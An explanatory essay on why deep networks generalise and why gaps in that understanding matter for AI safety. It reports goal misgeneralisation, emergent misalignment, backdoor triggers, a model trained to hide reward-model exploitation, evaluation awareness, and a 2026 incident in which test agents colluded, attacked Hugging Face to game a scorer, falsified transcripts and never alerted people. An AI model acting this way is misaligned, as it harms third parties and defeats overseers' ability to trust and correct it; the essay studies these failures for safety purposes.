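In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found the same delay in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks. They also induced it by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. They suggest that grokking may occur in any model whose search for a solution depends on both error and complexity.

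### A guarantee based on short descriptions

A long-standing theorem gives "simple" an exact meaning. Suppose that someone can describe a trained model in K bits, using a coding scheme fixed before anyone saw the training data. Suppose also that the n training examples and the new examples are independent draws from the same source. Leaving out smaller terms, it is then very likely that

test error − training error ≤ √(K ln 2 / 2n)

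The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance. The probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), because a long run of lucky examples is rare. There are at most 2^K models with K-bit descriptions, so the probability that any of them has a gap this large is at most 2^K × e^(−2nε²). This bound becomes small once 2nε² is larger than K ln 2, which gives the formula.

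For 50,000 examples and a model that takes 10,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 0.26. If the model makes no mistakes on the training data, it will very probably get at least about 74 per cent of new examples right. Storing a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, which raises the bound to about 15. That guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A useful guarantee therefore depends on how far someone can compress the model after training.

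The same calculation distinguishes Zhang's two kinds of network. A random choice among ten classes takes about 3.3 bits to record, so 50,000 random labels take about 166,000 bits, and no coding scheme can be expected to use far fewer. A network that reproduces all the labels must have a description at least about that long. The bound is then 1.07, which is too large to guarantee anything, as it should be for a network that has only memorised. A network that has learned what birds and trucks look like may have a much shorter description with the same number of weights.

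Wilson cites a 2022 result in which Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network with millions of weights and guaranteed, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that its error on CIFAR-10 was at most 16.6 per cent. Others have obtained meaningful bounds for language models. According to Wilson, larger models can take up less memory than smaller ones after both are trained and compressed, so adding weights need not weaken the guarantee.

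### Whether the mystery is solved

Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He argues that researchers found Zhang's result mysterious because they relied on theories that penalise a model for every function it could represent. Older theories, based on which functions a model is likely to represent, can in his view explain the result.

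Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations of this sort rely on an unproved assumption about simplicity. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, whereas the newer explanations call an individual model simple because it has, for example, small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects these properties to generalisation, and that the word "simplicity" makes the assumed connection look like an application of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

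Their objection is convincing for small weights, since a preference for lines over curves helped with the three points above only if the true relationship was a line. The objection is less convincing for short descriptions, because the bound is a theorem that applies to individual models. But the bound depends on the choice of coding scheme, and a model with a short description in one scheme may have a long one in another. The bound also does not explain why training finds models that compress well, or why such models fit photographs and text. Wilson answers partly with evidence that both networks and real-world data tend towards short descriptions, but he calls the reason for this tendency in larger networks "a fascinating open question".

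Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that understanding of deep learning "remains primitive". They and Wilson can both be right, although his title sounds like the opposite view. They cite him in support of the idea that deep learning favours simple functions, which they think captures something important, and they want to know how the architecture, the data and the training procedure produce that preference. Wilson denies that deep learning is fully understood, and lists the way networks learn their own features as one of its distinctive properties. Memorising random labels is compatible with statistical theory that long predates deep learning, but nobody can yet derive from that theory what a given training run will produce.

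### Whether gradient descent is responsible

Researchers have often looked for the source of simplicity in gradient descent. *Deep lifts*, an October 2026 preprint by Madhow and Wang, suggests that the architecture may supply much of it. They consider what they call the dumbest possible learning rule, which picks a network at random from all the weight settings that fit the training data. They prove that such a network will generalise if a much smaller network could have explained the data.

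The proof compares the number of good settings with the number of bad ones. Suppose a network with 5 units in each layer can do the task, and the actual network has 100 in each. Five units in each layer can copy the small network while the other 95 stay inactive. A layer has 100 × 100 = 10,000 incoming weights, and 9,500 of them come from inactive units. Those weights can take any permitted value without changing the output, so an enormous number of settings make the large network behave like the small one.

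Settings that generalise badly are unlikely to fit the data in the first place. A network that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of being right on 100 randomly drawn examples, and practically no chance of being right on 1,000. With enough data, the good settings vastly outnumber the bad ones that happen to fit. The resulting error rate is at most roughly

w × d × W × D / n

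where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of examples. If the small network has 2 layers of 5 units and the large one has 10 layers of 100, a million examples give 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 1 per cent. This leaves out constants and logarithms, which could make the real guarantee much weaker. Madhow and Wang also prove a version for data with some wrong labels, which the network has to fit as well.

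Nobody could use this learning rule in practice, and Madhow and Wang name its lack of realism as their main limitation. Their theorem shows that a network can generalise without gradient descent, but not that gradient descent makes no difference in real training. Experiments also suggest that networks can generalise without it. In one that Wilson cites, researchers guessed weights at random until they found some with a low loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. The theorem also requires that a small network could explain the data. That is plausible for a task with a short rule, such as modular addition, but much harder to check for the text used to train a chatbot.

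### Two proposals for a single mechanism

Two other 2026 preprints claim to explain the various puzzles with one theory. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) take the measure of similarity between inputs from Domingos's theorem about kernel machines and use it to divide the possible changes in a network's outputs on the training data into two groups. Training quickly makes the changes in one group, which they call the signal channel, and makes none of the changes in the other, which they call the reservoir. They prove that errors left in the reservoir cannot affect the network's output for any new input.

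Some noise still enters the signal channel, but Litman and Guo argue that training mostly averages it out because each update uses a different small batch of examples. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way every time, while the peculiarities of each batch push them in random directions. After 10,000 updates of equal size, steady pushes move the output 10,000 steps, while random ones typically move it about 100.

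They also prove that, with squared-error loss, the changes in a network's outputs on training data exactly determine the changes on new data. In one experiment, the predicted and actual changes on new data had a correlation of 0.991, though the relative error was still 16.5 per cent. The similarities between inputs changed a great deal during that run, so the result is an advance over older theories, which required those similarities to stay fixed.

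The exact result does not cover the usual loss for language models, which is not squared error. It also uses quantities measured during the training run, so it can account for a run afterwards, but engineers could not use it to predict how well a new architecture will generalise. Litman and Guo fit double descent, grokking and the fitting of noise into their scheme, but fitting in a known effect is easier than predicting a new one. Their practical proposal is a better test. It is a small change to a standard optimiser that skips weight changes on which the examples in a batch conflict too much. They report that it makes grokking five times faster, which other groups can check directly.

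*Neural Expansion* (preprint, October 2026) looks at inputs instead of outputs. Its method changes a training image steadily in one direction until the network assigns it to a different class. The distance covered is a "generalisation interval". Training lengthens these intervals, especially in directions that have little effect on the network's internal activity. On this account, a network classifies a new image correctly because the image lies within the generalisation interval of a training image of the same class.

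In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the average interval correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on new digits over ten passes through the data. This is weak evidence that the interval affects accuracy, because both quantities rise during training, as many others do. The preprint also reports that deliberately altering the intervals changes how well a network generalises, which is a stronger kind of evidence.

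But intervals describe where the boundaries between classes lie, and a boundary far from every training image can still be in the wrong place. The theory has to explain why training moves boundaries to places that also suit new images. The preprint's experiments cover several kinds of image classifier, with the small digit network as the default. It describes its perspective as complementary to existing theories, although its subtitle includes the phrase "a unified mechanism". Neither preprint has shown that a single mechanism accounts for generalisation in large language models.

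### What theory can predict

Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for the kind of theory they expect to emerge. It would predict totals and averages over a whole network, as physics does for a gas. Researchers would start with simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly, look for regularities in large networks, and test their predictions by experiment.

One such regularity concerns the learning rate and the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes. Gradient descent is stable only if the curvature is below 2 divided by the learning rate. In the network y = wx from the beginning of this account, with input 2 and squared error, the curvature is 2 × 2² = 8, so the learning rate must be below 0.25. This is why a learning rate of 0.1 worked and 0.3 made the loss grow.

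When engineers train a deep network using all the data for every update, the curvature typically rises until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, and then stays near that value instead of making training fail. Researchers can explain much of why it stays there, but they cannot explain the rise quantitatively for realistic networks.

Theory has been more useful for choosing learning rates. Normally the best learning rate falls as a network's layers get wider, so a value tuned on a small model is too high for a large one. By studying networks of unlimited width, theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates so that the best learning rate hardly changes with width. Engineers can then tune a small model and use the same setting for a large one. The mathematics strictly applies only at unlimited width, and does not fully explain why the method works so well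 at the widths engineers use.

Most importantly, engineers can predict the loss itself, and so estimate how well an expensive model will predict text before they train it. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new text falls according to a scaling law, a simple formula that depends on the amount of computing, the amount of data and the number of weights. If ten times as much computing lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.7, the simplest such law predicts that each further tenfold increase will multiply it by the same 0.9. The next two models should then reach 2.43 and about 2.19.

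Nobody knows why the loss follows such a law, or why it falls at the rate it does. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations based on the structure of the data, but say that no theory can reliably predict the rate for realistic networks. Engineers have to measure the rate on smaller models and assume the trend will continue.

A forecast of the loss is also a poor guide to particular abilities. The loss is an average over all the text, and an ability may affect only a small part of it. If answers to arithmetic problems make up one token in 100,000, and a model learns arithmetic so well that its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.00005.

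Steady progress can also look sudden on a task with many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole task succeeds 12 per cent of the time. If each step has a 99 per cent chance, the task succeeds 82 per cent of the time. Researchers could predict the jump if they knew which steps the task requires and how each improves with scale, but for most abilities they know neither. Barak told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that even in hindsight it was not straightforward to say why certain capabilities had emerged when they did. Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge said in the same article that nobody would know what GPT-5 could do until OpenAI had trained and tested it. Learning mechanics has not supplied the missing knowledge, since its successes so far concern losses, learning rates and other aggregates.

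### Which function a network has learned

All these results concern average error, and networks with similar scores can still behave differently. Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen demonstrated this in 2019 in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, an early language model from Google, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of a small final layer.

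On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tried sentences designed to catch a model that relies on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. On cases like this, the copies scored from 0 to 66 per cent. In the standard data, sentences that share many words usually do follow from one another, so a copy could do well there whether or not it took account of who did what to whom.

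In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and many colleagues, mostly at Google, called this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but differ in ways that matter in use. The group found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of illness from health records. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs, which differed only in their random starting values, scored much the same on ordinary test images. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data. The bound on short descriptions does not apply in such cases because it assumes that both sets of inputs come from the same source.

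Those experiments used models that are now old and small, so the variation in a current chatbot could be smaller or larger. Simon and colleagues collect less direct evidence from later models, which gives some reason to expect less variation. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Language models also tend to represent things more like image models do as they get larger and perform better. If large networks converge because they all learn the same structure from the data, their random starting values should matter less.

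However, whether networks appear to converge depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. Networks that are very similar on average could also still differ on unusual inputs. The 100 copies of BERT, for example, looked almost interchangeable until researchers tested them on sentences that revealed their differences.

Repeating McCoy's experiment with a modern model trained from scratch each time would be expensive. A hundred runs of Olmo 3, at about $2.75 million each, would cost about $275 million. Repeating only the fine-tuning, as McCoy and his colleagues did, would be much cheaper but would miss any differences that arise in pretraining.

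A developer with a single copy can still test it on inputs where the candidate functions disagree. Thinking of those inputs is easier when researchers understand part of the network's mechanism. OpenAI's team predicted that its small model would close too few brackets on very long lists only after finding the circuit that averaged the brackets. Without such a clue, developers cannot distinguish two functions that agree on every test, whether the functions concern brackets, sentences or the goals a system pursues.

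## Why gaps in understanding matter for safety

A developer who cannot tell which of several functions a network has learned has no firm basis for predicting what it will do in a new situation. Many people who worry about the safety of deep learning start from this point, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a network for its behaviour on the cases it meets in training.
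2. Networks with different internal dispositions can behave in the same way on those cases.
3. Nobody can yet reliably read off from a trained network which disposition it has.
4. Tests cover few of the situations a system will meet in use, and some models can tell a test from real use.
5. Good test results therefore do not assure good behaviour elsewhere.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, including some that have never arisen. Dry sugar has a disposition to dissolve in water, so saying that a network has a disposition does not imply that it wants anything.

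The conclusion that evidence is missing is weaker than the claim that AI systems are unsafe, and it does not imply that any system will behave badly. The stronger claim also requires that bad behaviour would do serious harm and that nothing else would prevent that harm. A program that sorts holiday photographs can do little harm, and a model with no connection to the outside world may have no way to do any.

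### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard illustration of the first two premises is a small network that plays the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent that ran to the right would have earned the same reward as one that sought the coin.

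The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system stays competent in new conditions but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its makers rewarded. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of competence, because a capable system can do more in pursuit of the wrong goal.

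The size of the effect is easy to misjudge because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

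"Run right" is a guess about what the agent learned. The agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, although further experiments favoured the simpler "run right". Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of the agent that chose its moves and the part that estimated its future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. There may therefore be no single answer to what goal such a system has.

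In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The team then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

The coin problem was easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to seek it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle a coin placed anywhere. A little variety in training can therefore distinguish two goals that would otherwise look the same, provided that someone knows which goals to distinguish. The researchers knew because they had chosen where to put the coin. A company that trains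 a general assistant on millions of problems does not have a list of everything that coincided with a high score.

These were small networks in artificial games, built to make the failure likely. The experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in large language models, which are trained on far more varied material.

### What the training examples do not reveal

Two findings from 2025 suggest that working out a model's disposition by reading its training data is harder than it sounds.

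Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions, whereas the original model almost never did. The version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50 per cent for some models. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's makers or users intend.

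*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise in the study when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. Insecure code alone was evidently not enough to cause it. A plausible explanation is that training made the model more like an assistant that would slip bad code to an unsuspecting user, and that such an assistant would behave badly in other ways too. Nothing in the examples described this broader behavior, and a person checking them for offensive statements would have found only code.

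Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise. A tester who did not know the phrase could have asked thousands of questions without finding anything wrong.

In the other finding, the training examples look innocent. Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the student sometimes took on the teacher's trait and answered that cats were its favourite animal, although the lists contained no reference to cats. Cloud's team called this subliminal learning.

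The effect seems less strange in a network with two weights that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose that both weights start at zero, and that someone copies the network and changes the copy's weights to 1 and 1. The copy is the teacher and the original is the student. The student learns to imitate the teacher on a single input, (1, 2), for which the teacher outputs 3. Gradient descent takes the student's weights to 0.6 and 1.2. On the input (1, 0), which it was not trained on, the student's output rises from 0 to 0.6, most of the way to the teacher's output of 1.

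Training might not change a student that starts with different weights. If those weights were 5 and −1, the student would already output 3 on the training input, so after training it would still output 5 on the other input. Cloud and colleagues likewise found that traits did not generally pass between models built on different base models.

The practical importance of subliminal learning is unsettled. LoRA, the method named in the title of the 2026 paper, is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by restricting the change in the weights to a small number of independent directions. If this restriction causes the effect, as the paper proposes, ordinary training may not transmit traits in the same way. But the paper's experiments used models with published weights, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The explanation may not cover OpenAI's GPT-4o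 and GPT-4.1 models, in which the effect had appeared reliably.

### Whether partial understanding helps

If the examples do not reveal a model's disposition, researchers can look inside the model. Circuit tracing has so far explained only parts of the computation on some prompts, and a model's chain of thought can leave out what influenced its answer, so the third premise is still true, though less so than it used to be. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after the kind of fine-tuning that Betley's team had studied. They found a handful of features linked to the misaligned answers and called the most important one a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made a normal model give misaligned answers, and its activity helped predict which models were misaligned. Fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred good examples was enough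 to repair it.

In that case, people did learn something about a disposition from a network's internals. But they already knew the disposition was there, and they had a version of the same model without it for comparison. A company that has just trained a new model has no such version.

In a 2025 essay, "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI", Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued against the hope that interpretability will eventually be able to certify that a model is safe. He pointed out that the tools make errors and miss things, and that finding no sign of deception does not prove there is none. He still wanted developers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. His objection counts against a proposed remedy, but not against the argument that gaps in understanding matter for safety. If he is right, nobody will be able to reliably determine a model's dispositions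 from its internals for a long time, perhaps ever.

Unreliable methods can still be valuable in combination. If two methods each miss a tenth of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated, using both would miss only a hundredth. The second method adds nothing if it misses the same models as the first. Examining a model's internals is useful partly because it may fail in different cases from testing its behaviour.

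In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether such methods could expose a hidden problem that they had deliberately trained into a language model. They first trained the model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid admitting that it did so. The model also exploited some flaws that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a set of specific behaviors.

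Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They examined features, searched the data and questioned the model. The fourth team could only question the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging evidence that partial understanding helps, but four teams is a small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the exercise doesn't show how much each helped. The data included documents that described the flaws, so investigators could get close to the answer with a good search. A disposition that arose by accident might leave no such documents, and nobody would have told the investigators that there was something to find.

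### What tests leave out

The fourth premise begins with the fact that a model that passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet very probably has a failure rate below 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a billion requests could still fail 300,000 times. Like the bound based on short descriptions, this guarantee no longer holds if people use the model for things the tests did not include.

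OpenAI met this problem in 2026 with a model it had trained to work on tasks for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI attributes the risk partly to the model's persistence, since a system that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something unwanted. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, added monitoring, and then restored access to some staff. The new tests should catch those failures if they happen again, but OpenAI did not have them until it had seen what to test for.

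Test results may also be a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It might behave well only because it is being watched, or recklessly because it thinks the consequences are imaginary.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about where it came from, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. The model's score for the transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test, so four out of five gave 0.8.

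Li and colleagues measured each model's performance by how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would give a rate of 50 per cent. The 12 models' rates ranged from 76 to 89 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than that developer's older ones. Several developers have released more capable models since.

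The models were far from perfect judges, and they tended to mistake real interactions for tests. In a separate comparison, six models read real coding sessions, and about half of their answers wrongly classed the session as a test. The answers also depended on the style of the model that had taken part in the session, which can make one model look better at recognizing tests than another when it isn't.

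Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested. They treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly. Other evidence suggests that some models do notice tests unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being in a test in about 20 per cent of cases early in its training and 80 per cent by the end. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model's behaviour on safety tests changed as a result. Recognising a test can therefore affect behaviour, but nobody has established how much it distorts the published safety results of current models.

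A defender of testing can reply that tests do find serious problems. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, a decision that didn't require anyone to understand the model's weights. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes remarks that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, made to the Wall Street Journal. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

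This is a good argument for testing, but a bad result is more informative than a good one. If a model deceives its testers, they know it can deceive people, whereas a model that doesn't may be honest, may not have met the situation in which it would deceive, or may have recognised the test. The safety argument is only about what can be concluded from good results, so the cancelled release does not refute it.

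### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software using one specified weakness. During the tests, hundreds of agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate how the agents had behaved and reasoned. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

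The investigators could describe much of what happened. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use, but its filters for hacking requests were switched off for the tests.

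They could also report the reasons the agents wrote down. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved in the required way. Agents given such tasks looked for a way to fool the scoring program, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. METR classified about 60 per cent of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scoring and about 30 per cent as mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts, but it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

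The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out, and the attack was useless even for the purpose they gave for it.

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back from particular steps for ethical reasons. A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which an agent did.

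All this describes what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. It does not explain why training produced models that reason this way. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, along with whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

At least three explanations fit what METR found. The impossible tasks may have pushed the agents to extreme behaviour. Rewards in training may have favoured models that look for flaws in a scoring program. Or the models may have learned to cooperate with other agents so thoroughly that they treated one another's requests as instructions. One researcher raised this last possibility with METR because training had sometimes involved such cooperation. All three explanations could be true, but they call for different fixes. For example, removing the impossible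 tasks would do little about a general readiness to follow other agents.

An experiment that gave the same model only solvable tasks, for example, could help separate them. METR could not run one on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for the investigators. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents themselves had introduced small falsifications into at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

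According to The Decoder, METR wrote in an earlier post that a full investigation would need to establish, among other things, whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned countermeasures would address its causes. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

The incident supports the safety argument only in part. It shows that people can see a model's actions and read its written reasoning and still not know which disposition training gave it. But much of what went wrong was a failure of ordinary computer security. The agents could reach one another and the internet because of weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, and engineers can find and fix such weaknesses without knowing anything about the model's weights. OpenAI has also said that agents were already exchanging unauthorised messages during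 training in May. Closer attention to these warnings might have prevented the attack.

### Medicines and human experts

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher and bioethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful evidence that a medical AI system is accurate can matter more than an explanation of how it reaches its results. Doctors already prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it steadies a patient's mood, and they once used aspirin without knowing how it worked.

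Plausible explanations have also given doctors false confidence. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which can kill. But a large trial found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die than those who took a placebo. A convincing explanation of how a network works could be just as misleading if nobody also tested the network.

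London's argument works well for a system with one defined task, such as finding tumours in scans, where doctors can later check whether it was right. It applies less well to a general-purpose agent, because testing such an agent covers less of its eventual use than a drug trial does. Regulators approve a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose, and the patients in the trial resemble those who will take it. When they don't, the trial can miss serious harms. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in the 1950s, caused severe birth defects when taken during pregnancy, which its makers had not established was safe. People give a general-purpose agent new kinds of task every day, so they often use it for something nobody has tested, like patients taking a drug for an untested condition.

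A pill also acts in the same way whether or not it is part of a trial. Patients and doctors may act differently in a trial, so researchers commonly keep them from knowing who has received the drug and who has received the placebo. A model that can recognise tests may detect whether it is being tested or is in real use. The equivalent of a blind trial would require tests that look much more like real use.

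Human experts are a closer comparison, because people can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently afterwards. Hospital managers cannot inspect a surgeon's brain, so they rely on her training, her record and her colleagues' opinion of her. But they also know a great deal about people in general, and can expect that she, like them, gets tired, fears disgrace and cares about at least some other people. Nobody has comparable experience of how a new kind of model behaves in conditions where its makers have not observed it.

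Surgeons also differ from one another, so one surgeon's bad judgement does not affect every operation, whereas copies of a model share the same weights and are likely to share the same faults. METR counted 533 agents active in the message exchange when the attack on Hugging Face took off, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Among 533 human contractors, several would probably have refused and at least one would probably have reported it to a manager.

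The comparisons show that not knowing how a system works is not by itself a reason to reject it. Trust can rest on good evidence about outcomes, limits on how people use the system, and ways to notice and stop harm. How much trust an AI system deserves therefore depends on whether its makers can provide these.

### Safety cases

In industries where failure can kill many people, a company often has to set out this support in a written safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company has to make this argument before it puts the system into use, so it cannot wait for someone to prove that the system is dangerous.

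The "given context" is hard to specify for an AI assistant that accepts any request in plain language. A safety case for a railway signal can list the trains, speeds and faults the signal has to handle, but nobody can write such a list for the assistant. Its makers can narrow the context by limiting its tools and permissions, which makes the safety case easier to support but the assistant less useful.

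The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that testing before release has become harder because models now distinguish more often between tests and real use. It does not recommend particular policies, but it describes stacking several safeguards so that the failure of one does not lead to disaster. Nanda applied the same reasoning to interpretability.

OpenAI proposed guidelines along these lines on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each level of capability brings new complexity. Engineers can calculate the load that a wing will bear from the properties of its materials, but they have no similar calculation for what a model will do when it has an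 impossible task and access to other agents.

Several of the proposals address weak points in the safety argument. Developers would avoid rewarding models that cheat in training, review the training problems by hand as well as with AI, and store records of the agents' actions where the agents cannot alter them. They would also track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds at which this would block further progress. The automated graders that score a model in training would not see its chain of thought, so that training would not teach the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. The blogger thezvi did not know whether the proposals would be enough, but thought putting them fully into practice would be a large improvement.

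OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases, required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI says it depends heavily on containment because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. It therefore does not treat good behaviour in training as sufficient assurance, and tries to limit the damage a badly behaved model could do. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out of the training systems to test the containment.

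Containment is easiest to maintain during training, when a model needs little access to outside systems. Customers buy an agent so that it can use their files, accounts and software, and each permission they grant weakens containment. OpenAI acknowledges that alignment and controls on the wider system become more important as a model gains access. Monitoring can still catch some failures then, but a safety case for a widely used agent has to rely more on evidence about what the model is disposed to do, which developers find hardest to obtain.
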